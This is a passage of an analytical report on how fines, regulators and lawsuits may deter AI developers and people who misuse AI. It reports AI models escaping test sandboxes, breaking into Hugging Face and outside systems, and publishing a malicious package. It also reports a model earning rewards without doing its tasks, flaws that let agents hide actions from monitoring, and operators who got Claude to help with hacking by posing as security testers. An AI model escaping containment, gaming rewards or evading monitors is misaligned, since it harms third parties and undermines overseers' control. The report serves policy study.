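The duty to publish a summary of a model's training data is a better test, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the Commission's AI Office by 29 August 2026, when the office sent its first formal requests for information. Some may have been relying on the two extra years that the Act allows for models released before August 2025. The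 others had apparently ignored a legal duty for up to a year while nobody could fine them.

The prospect of regulation seems to change how companies organise themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of the studies found that companies that expect regulation write internal policies, create specialist posts and set aside money for responsible AI, even before anyone enforces the rules. Employees who want more testing also cite regulatory risk to persuade their managers, which works best in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Practitioners in Europe were more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere and often credited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Practitioners ranked privacy as their top concern in each of four surveys.

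However, a company can create roles and policies without building safer systems. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than developing and launching products. A few studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy the regulator but doesn't change its practices. Legal scholars had earlier described the same pattern in personnel departments after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws.

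Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly records what employees believe about their employers' motives, and an employee who used the law to win an argument may credit the law with a decision managers would have made anyway. Few of the studies dealt with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where conditions may differ.

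### Where companies release their models

Companies' most visible response to regulation has been to change where and when they release models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, 11 percent were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

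GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data. The model ranked highest at the time was never delayed in the UK and only once in the EU. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, although European software developers could build on the model from the start.

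The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but companies held back about 41 of 375 releases (11 percent) in the EU and about 26 (7 percent) in the UK. GovAI's researchers think the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If companies were reacting to the aggressive enforcement, the threat was working. But if they stayed away because they couldn't tell what would count as compliance, the EU was also keeping out companies that were willing to comply.

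Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules or because the companies had built up their legal departments. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. US export controls, which work by denial rather than by the threat of punishment, later had a more drastic effect, leading Anthropic to pull its widely available model Fable and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations.

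GovAI's researchers had to judge the causes of the delays from public sources, and a company that dislikes a regulation may blame it for a delay that had several causes. The delays are also weak evidence about safety. In most of these cases the company had already trained the model and released it in the United States, so European law affected where the company sold the model more than how it built it. Keeping a model out of Europe does not protect Europeans from someone elsewhere who uses it for a cyberattack.

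The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had delayed any release, but their data end before the Commission could impose fines. The Act gave models released before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, which provided a small test of whether developers hurry to beat a rule, as some forest owners in North Carolina did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so each missed the cutoff by less than a week. Neither company seems to have thought the extra time worth a slightly earlier launch, perhaps because developers replace their models so quickly that few models would benefit for the full two years. Other companies may have hurried to release models before the cutoff.

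### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a blog summary of the change, reports that the company had hoped its competitors would make similar promises and that governments would legislate. OpenAI and Google published their own safety policies, but no other developer promised to stop training, and the US federal government passed no such law. Anthropic replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

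If this account is right, the expectation of future rules helped sustain the promise. A developer loses little by restraining itself first if it expects the law to bind its competitors soon. Once it stops expecting that, it must either fall behind or drop its promise. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, teams willing to pledge likewise act safely only when their competitors also pledge.

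However, competition alone could explain the decision. Anthropic dropped the promise even though the EU's power to fine was only about five months away. It still slowed down at times afterwards, interrupting training several times that year.

### Test models that broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

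OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the same model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests.

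Both companies then halted some of their work, just as the Commission gained its power to fine them. The new power may not have caused the pauses, since both companies gave other reasons and Anthropic had slowed its training for similar reasons earlier in the year.

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on a new model | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly |
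| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Staff were producing faulty tasks faster than they could check them |
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| July and August | Anthropic paused hacking tests, and later its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems |
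| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face intrusion and the hacking ability of its next model |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

### Why the companies said they paused

The August pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pauses to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026),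 that it could not rule this out. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the pauses to the incidents. The company told Axios that the training pauses were meant to allow time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Neither company mentions the AI Act or the prospect of a fine in its account of the pauses.

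The order of events also suggests that the EU's new power was not the main cause. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's February and April interruptions came months before the Commission could fine anyone. In April it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. A company that slows down every two or three months would quite likely have done so near 2 August anyway.

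Political pressure may also have caused the August pauses. Thairath reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, about a week before OpenAI announced its training pause. But OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it would slow work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required this, and that a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. The White House accord was signed at the end of September, too late to explain the August pauses. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry became public the same week as the accord, but the companies may have known about it earlier.

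The pauses were expensive, so they were more than symbolic. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of its training tasks during the April freeze, and reinstated those tasks only after its staff had fixed them.

Even so, enforcement may have played some part. Both companies had signed the code of practice, which committed them to reducing risks, reporting incidents and taking corrective measures. A company that ignored such an intrusion would have been an obvious candidate for the first fine. Its lawyers might also advise it not to write that it was acting out of fear of a regulator, because that could look like an admission. The companies' silence about enforcement is therefore only weak evidence that it had no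 effect. Customers, possible lawsuits and the companies' own concerns also favoured a pause, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much the threat of a fine added.

The companies may also have doubted that the law applied. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in these cases. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the European market. If the official is right, the Act gives developers a reason to isolate their tests more securely, but much less reason to delay a training run they expect to contain.

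OpenAI's September pause came after the Commission had gained its powers, but it followed the same pattern. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October without waiting for the Commission. The Commission only began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents that month, and by December it was planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

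### What outsiders could learn

The threat of enforcement may have influenced what the companies disclosed more. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a blog post, which conflicts with the officials' account unless the member did not know about the private briefing.

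OpenAI had little chance of keeping its incident secret, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack. Anthropic's disclosure is more informative because the company found its incidents by searching its own records. The Commission was about to gain the power to demand documents, which gave Anthropic a good reason to come forward first, much as an offender might confess to get a lower fine. But Anthropic also had a reputation for openness to protect, and OpenAI had just made a similar admission.

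A company can disclose only what it knows about itself. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR, an AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate independently. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A regulator that depended on Anthropic's reports could not have learned of the January intrusion for about seven months.

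OpenAI had similar difficulties. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

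A regulator can see much more of a model's release than of its training. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training-data summary or is selling a model in France, and GovAI could compare Europe with the United States. But if the prospect of a fine leads a company to postpone a training run or start one early, there may be no public sign of it. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after a well-known pause, but did not say so publicly until 23 October.

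## Which regulators and courts can carry out a threat

The European Commission's AI Office has wider powers over AI developers than any other regulator. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, take the model off the European market and fine its developer. American agencies and states have narrower powers. Courts can award very large sums, but only after somebody sues. The earlier checklist for a believable threat, with enforcement lag added, applies to all of them.

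### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and set a deadline. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's safety duties, so a company can't reduce its potential fine by refusing to answer.

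If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes how companies must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts under procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026. Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

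The Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

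Exclusion from the EU market can cost a company far more than a fine. A company with a turnover of $40bn, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $8bn in sales if it were excluded for a year, compared with a maximum fine of $1.2bn. But European businesses and public services would lose access to the model, which makes the Commission less likely to order a long ban.

A regulator can get results quickly by restricting a product until the company complies. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. These changes were modest, but OpenAI made them about 20 months before the authority announced its €15m fine in December 2024.

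### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The Commission first used its new powers over model providers in late August 2026, when it sent them requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests in the middle of that week, before Saturday 29 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

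The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It also asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin reports that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In October, it emerged that the Commission had also sent requests about the summer's intrusions by AI agents. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about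 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

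Earlier cases under other EU laws give a rough idea of how long a fine would take. The Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, 13 months after opening proceedings, and fined X under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, after almost two years. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI in January 2027 and works at a similar pace, a fine would come between February 2028 and January 2029. Even without an appeal, that is 19 to 30 months after the July 2026 intrusion, longer than the 18 months the racing labs in Gan's model would take to finish.

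### Whether the law covers a model under test

The dispute over whether the AI Act applies to the intrusions is about its exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as having entered service because it escaped during development.

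Commission officials would apply the Act to an escape that affects the EU market, and they compare such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development as well as use. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act but does not bind them, states that such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

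The argument from Article 55 seems stronger because it does not depend on treating an escape as a release. But the court would still have to reconcile it with the exemption. If a developer thinks the Commission has an even chance of winning that dispute, the expected fine in the original example falls from $0.20bn to $0.10bn.

The dispute matters most for models that a company never intends to sell. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell believes, a developer that uses a powerful model only to speed up its own research might never fall under the safety duties. However, one duty applies early. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing, or learning that it will pass, 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know that a large training run is under way without having clear authority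 to stop it.

### Staff, informants and American pressure

The AI Office is small for the number of companies it oversees. Soares reports that 145 people worked there in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. More than 30 companies received the first requests, so the office has about one compliance official for each of them. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget, though an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 described the expansion as already under way. Because the office has so few staff, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

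Outsiders can make up for some of the shortage. The AI Office can draw on whistleblowers, complaints from other companies, and a panel of independent scientists. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can alert the office to dangerous models by a simple majority vote. An alert can lead to an information request or an evaluation. But these experts mostly work outside the companies, and at a meeting with Virkkunen in October, they warned that many incidents may go unreported.

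The Commission's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic may affect how many companies report their own incidents. Both firms told the Commission about their intrusions and may now be the first to face proceedings. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta, but the reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could keep other companies from concluding that silence is safer by visibly reducing fines for those that come forward, or by investigating those that did not.

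The United States has made European fines riskier to impose. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890m under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In the earlier model of credibility, such a threat increases the enforcer's loss from punishing. The Commission knew that Trump opposed such fines and announced this one anyway, which is some evidence that it would act against an AI company too. It would need more resolve to ban an AI model that European businesses use every day.

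Politicians in Brussels also take a risk if they don't act. In July, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new penalties, and Touzet said the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years. Uuk describes a later open letter asking for the full range of measures, up to removal from the market. After the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, European leaders hoped cooperation on AI would become easier, though the president can still impose many trade measures without Congress.

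### Federal measures in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026. According to Axios, as cited by Bot Mutiny, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. A company that resists such a demand may have to defend its refusal in court.

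The FTC has no law written for dangerous training runs, so it relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and seek a penalty if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed to pay $5bn in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum share under the AI Act, but it came seven years after the order.

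The FTC can more easily pursue a developer that publishes a safety policy and secretly breaks it than one that never made a promise. The threat of enforcement may therefore encourage vaguer policies, unless another law requires developers to make specific promises.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot fine a company or stop a release, and its dedicated budget has been roughly $10m a year. Its tests could still help an enforcer by revealing a dangerous ability before release. But if the government used the results as grounds for punishment, developers might stop offering their models for testing.

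The White House accord of September 2026, which sets no penalties, also depends on cooperation. According to the Associated Press, it calls for a board committee and an outside auditor at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. An auditor's criticism could embarrass a company that breaks the accord, or give the FTC evidence that the company misled the public.

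A bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would introduce daily penalties. These partly solve the problem of delay, because the company owes more the longer it continues. In the original example, starting an unsafe run now instead of in a year is worth $0.5bn, or about $1.4m a day. If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, a daily penalty would have to exceed $5.5m to remove that gain. Congress would also have to decide when the violation ends, since a company cannot undo a training run it has finished.

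### State laws and federal preemption

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500m have stricter duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's research exemption may leave out such models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation.

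SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers might not have to report a hacking incident that injures nobody, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

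New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish and follow a safety framework but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which may help the state find unreported violations.

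Both laws mainly punish companies for hiding information or breaking their own safety policies. They make detection easier, but a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a less demanding policy. They also let a developer train a dangerous model as long as the developer describes its precautions honestly and follows them.

Federal law could override state law, known as preemption, and remove even these penalties. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. But a company that thinks there is a 40 percent chance of preemption before a case ends will discount the expected penalty by 40 percent. Preemption would strengthen deterrence if Congress replaced the state laws with daily penalties in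 the millions, but without a replacement, companies would lose a reason to report incidents promptly.

### Lawsuits

Liability deters by making a company expect to pay for harm that better safeguards would have prevented. Plaintiffs can sue without waiting for a regulator, and they have financial reasons to continue when a government would rather settle. They can also obtain internal documents that show what the company knew. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion at Hugging Face, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

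Copyright law shows how effective a lawsuit can be. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a class action that authors had filed only 13 months earlier over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was about 30 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, ten times the share that the AI Act allows as a fine. It helped the authors that they could identify the copied books and that US copyright law sets fixed ranges of damages, so they did not have to prove how much money each copy had cost them.

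Victims of an unsafe model would usually also have to prove that the model caused their loss and, in a negligence case, that reasonable safeguards would have prevented it. The plaintiff in the Hugging Face suit faces a further difficulty. California's computer crime law concerns people who knowingly access a system without permission, so a court may have to decide whether OpenAI acted knowingly if its agents broke in without instructions.

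Suppose a careless training run causes $2bn in damage. If plaintiffs have a 50 percent chance of tracing the damage to the developer and a 40 percent chance of then proving negligence, the developer's expected payment is $0.4bn. If payment comes five years after the damage and the developer discounts future money at 15 percent a year, the expected cost falls to $0.20bn, the same as the fine in the original example. The damage may also come years after the run, which would reduce the figure further.

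Lawsuits over large disasters can take much longer to resolve. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, a jury awarded $5bn in punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court reduced the award to about $0.5bn in 2008. Exxon could have paid either sum, but an AI company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The judgment-proof problem would then limit how much the threat of a lawsuit could deter it.

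Courts can also issue injunctions, which order a company to stop doing something before it causes harm. A plaintiff would need a legal right to sue and evidence of the danger early enough to use it. Both are hard to get when the training run is secret and the possible victims are the public at large.

### Penalties compared with revenue

The maximum EU fine is easy to calculate for a company with published accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported audited revenue of $403bn for 2025, so a fine of 3 percent would be about $12bn. For Meta, with revenue of $201bn, it would be about $6bn. Both companies earn most of this money from advertising, so a fine for an AI model could also take profits from their older businesses.

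The revenue figures usually quoted for OpenAI and Anthropic are run rates, which multiply a recent period's revenue to estimate a full year. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70bn, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65bn. Three percent of these figures would be about $2.1bn for OpenAI and $2bn for Anthropic. The legal maximum fines would differ because the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year.

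The difference is large for a company that grows quickly. OpenAI's run rate for 2025 was a little over $20bn. If that rate grew smoothly to $70bn over nine months, the company would have received only about $30bn in that time. A fine in 2026 would have been based on 2025 turnover, so it could hardly have exceeded $0.6bn, or about three days of revenue at the September rate.

A slow investigation could therefore lead to a larger fine. If the preceding year means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law, a company whose turnover doubles every year faces a maximum fine eight times as high after three years. Discounting at 15 percent a year would reduce the present value of that fine by only about a third. But a company that has grown eightfold may be much harder for a government to punish.

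State penalties are tiny by comparison. At a run rate of $70bn, OpenAI takes in $1m in less than eight minutes and $3m in about 23. The attorney general could allege several violations, but it would take 500, each drawing the maximum penalty of $1m, to cancel the $0.5bn gain in the original example. Illinois's SB 315 would change this only if its penalties were far larger. The state laws can still matter because evidence obtained under them can reach an enforcer that can impose larger sanctions.

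The table applies the checklist to the four kinds of enforcer that can impose a binding sanction.

| Condition | EU AI Office | FTC | California and New York | Liability suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Written duties, but a dispute over testing | Clearer for broken promises than for unsafe training | Clear for publication and reporting; safety standards come largely from the company | Courts often decide afterwards what care was reasonable |
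| Detection in time | Document requests, model tests and informants; relied on self-reports for the main 2026 intrusions | Can demand documents, but acted after public incidents | Reports due within days, though some intrusions may not qualify | Usually begins after harm |
| Attribution | Easy when a developer reports itself | Easy for a company's own statements | Easy for missing reports | Hard when several models could have caused the harm |
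| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market | Usually an order first; billions possible for breaking it | $1m to $3m per violation | Potentially billions, limited by the company's assets |
| Will to act | Sent requests within a month; no fine yet, and US retaliation is possible | Sent demands, under an administration that prefers voluntary measures | State officials can act alone, but preemption could stop them | Plaintiffs have their own reasons to proceed |
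| Assurance | The code of practice helps; companies that disclosed incidents face the first probes | Honest statements protect against deception claims, less so against unfairness claims | Fairly strong for companies that report and follow their policies | Proper care protects under negligence, not strict liability |
| Lag | Perhaps 19 to 30 months from the July 2026 intrusion to a fine | Seven years from order to penalty for Facebook | Days for a report, longer for a penalty | 13 months for Anthropic's copyright settlement, 19 years for Exxon Valdez |

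## Whether people who misuse AI systems can be deterred

Almost anyone with an internet connection can misuse a finished AI model to commit fraud, break into computers or look for help with a weapon. Deterring these users depends on the same condition as deterring developers, but several of its terms are much smaller for users.

### Why users are harder to threaten

To punish a hacker, the authorities have to notice the attack, identify the attacker and arrest him. Suppose a hacker expects to make $100,000 and would find prison as bad as losing $1m. If he lives in the same country as his victims, the chances of these three steps might be 50, 50 and 80 percent, which gives a 20 percent chance of punishment. His expected cost is $200,000, so the attack isn't worth it. If he lives in a country that won't extradite him, the chance of arrest might be 4 percent instead of 80, which cuts the chance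 of punishment to 1 percent. His expected cost falls to $10,000, so he goes ahead.

Hackers who work for a state are even harder to deter, because the state rewards them for attacking. A threat has to influence the government itself, which weighs the value of the stolen information against the damage from sanctions.

Some attackers are willing to die, so raising the chance of punishment does not deter them. They may still give up if they expect the attack to fail, and the threat of punishment may deter the people who supply or finance them, who may want to stay alive and free.

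The number of possible offenders matters too. If 10,000 people want to misuse a model and the threat of prison stops 99 percent of them, 100 remain. That would be an extraordinary success against fraud, but it could still be a disaster if the misuse involved a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

Four kinds of enforcer can respond to misuse.

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
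| Police and prosecutors | Arrest offenders, seize money, seek prison sentences | They must identify the offender and be able to reach him |
| Sanctions authorities | Freeze assets and forbid business with the target | Many targets have no assets or business abroad |
| Intelligence agencies | Trace attacks and disrupt the attackers' equipment | Publishing evidence may reveal how they obtained it |
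| AI providers | Refuse requests, close accounts, report users | Users can steal access or switch to another model |

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. They escaped notice at first, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

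Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though its report does not give the evidence. Over the next ten days, it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its tools for detecting hacking. The report mentions no arrest, indictment or sanction.

Losing some accounts is a mild penalty for an intelligence operation. It may not even have ended the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

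Similar campaigns have since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. The increase doesn't show that a harsher response would have failed, because nobody tried one and because better models and free attack software also made such campaigns easier. The report also covers biological misuse and weapons development, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) links the report's cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. In each case, Anthropic disrupted the activity and, where it thought appropriate, shared information with the authorities.

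### Finding out who did it

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or an experienced gang. Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because one person with AI can now run a campaign that recently required a skilled team. Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, accessing AI only through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

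South Korean investigators faced a similar problem after hackers stole data on about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, and smaller numbers at other banks, in autumn 2026. By early October they had traced the attacks to 19 internet addresses in 12 countries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe*. They had also found traces of a Chinese-language hacking tool, but the tool's code is public, so investigators could not tell from the traces who had used it.

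Sometimes people even disagree about whether a crime occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) reports a security firm's finding that an unknown user stole 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies over about a month. Several of the agencies said they had found no breach. Anthropic closed the accounts, but a prosecutor would have had no suspect and perhaps no victim willing to cooperate.

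### Prosecutions and sanctions

Police have done better against offenders in their own country. According to Pulse Nigeria's *American man uses ChatGPT to plan bank robbery*, a man in Nebraska asked ChatGPT about police response times before robbing a bank in February 2026. Six months later, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Cameras had filmed his face and car, so investigators did not need his chats to find him.

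Detection can also depend on luck. HeadTopics' *Former ADF Cyber Officer Jack Bell Sentenced for AI-Generated Child Abuse* describes an Australian man who used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, to produce illegal sexual material in spring 2025. Police found it only because they were searching phones in an unrelated fraud inquiry. His conviction, reported in November 2026, came about 18 months after the last offence. The judge stressed the need to deter others, but people who hear about the case may also learn that he could easily have escaped detection.

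South Korea made its first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case in 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million records, starting in September 2025. Police began investigating in June 2026, after a victim complained, and arrested the alleged ringleader on 15 October, 13 months after the first attacks. He reportedly began using AI extensively in August, after police had started catching his accomplices. If so, their arrests did not deter him, though he may not have known about them.

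The victims did more to make this crime unprofitable. The group demanded about $272,000 from 38 organisations, but only one paid, sending $226, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. Fraud can bring in far more money. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) describes three men accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to obtain large bank transfers.

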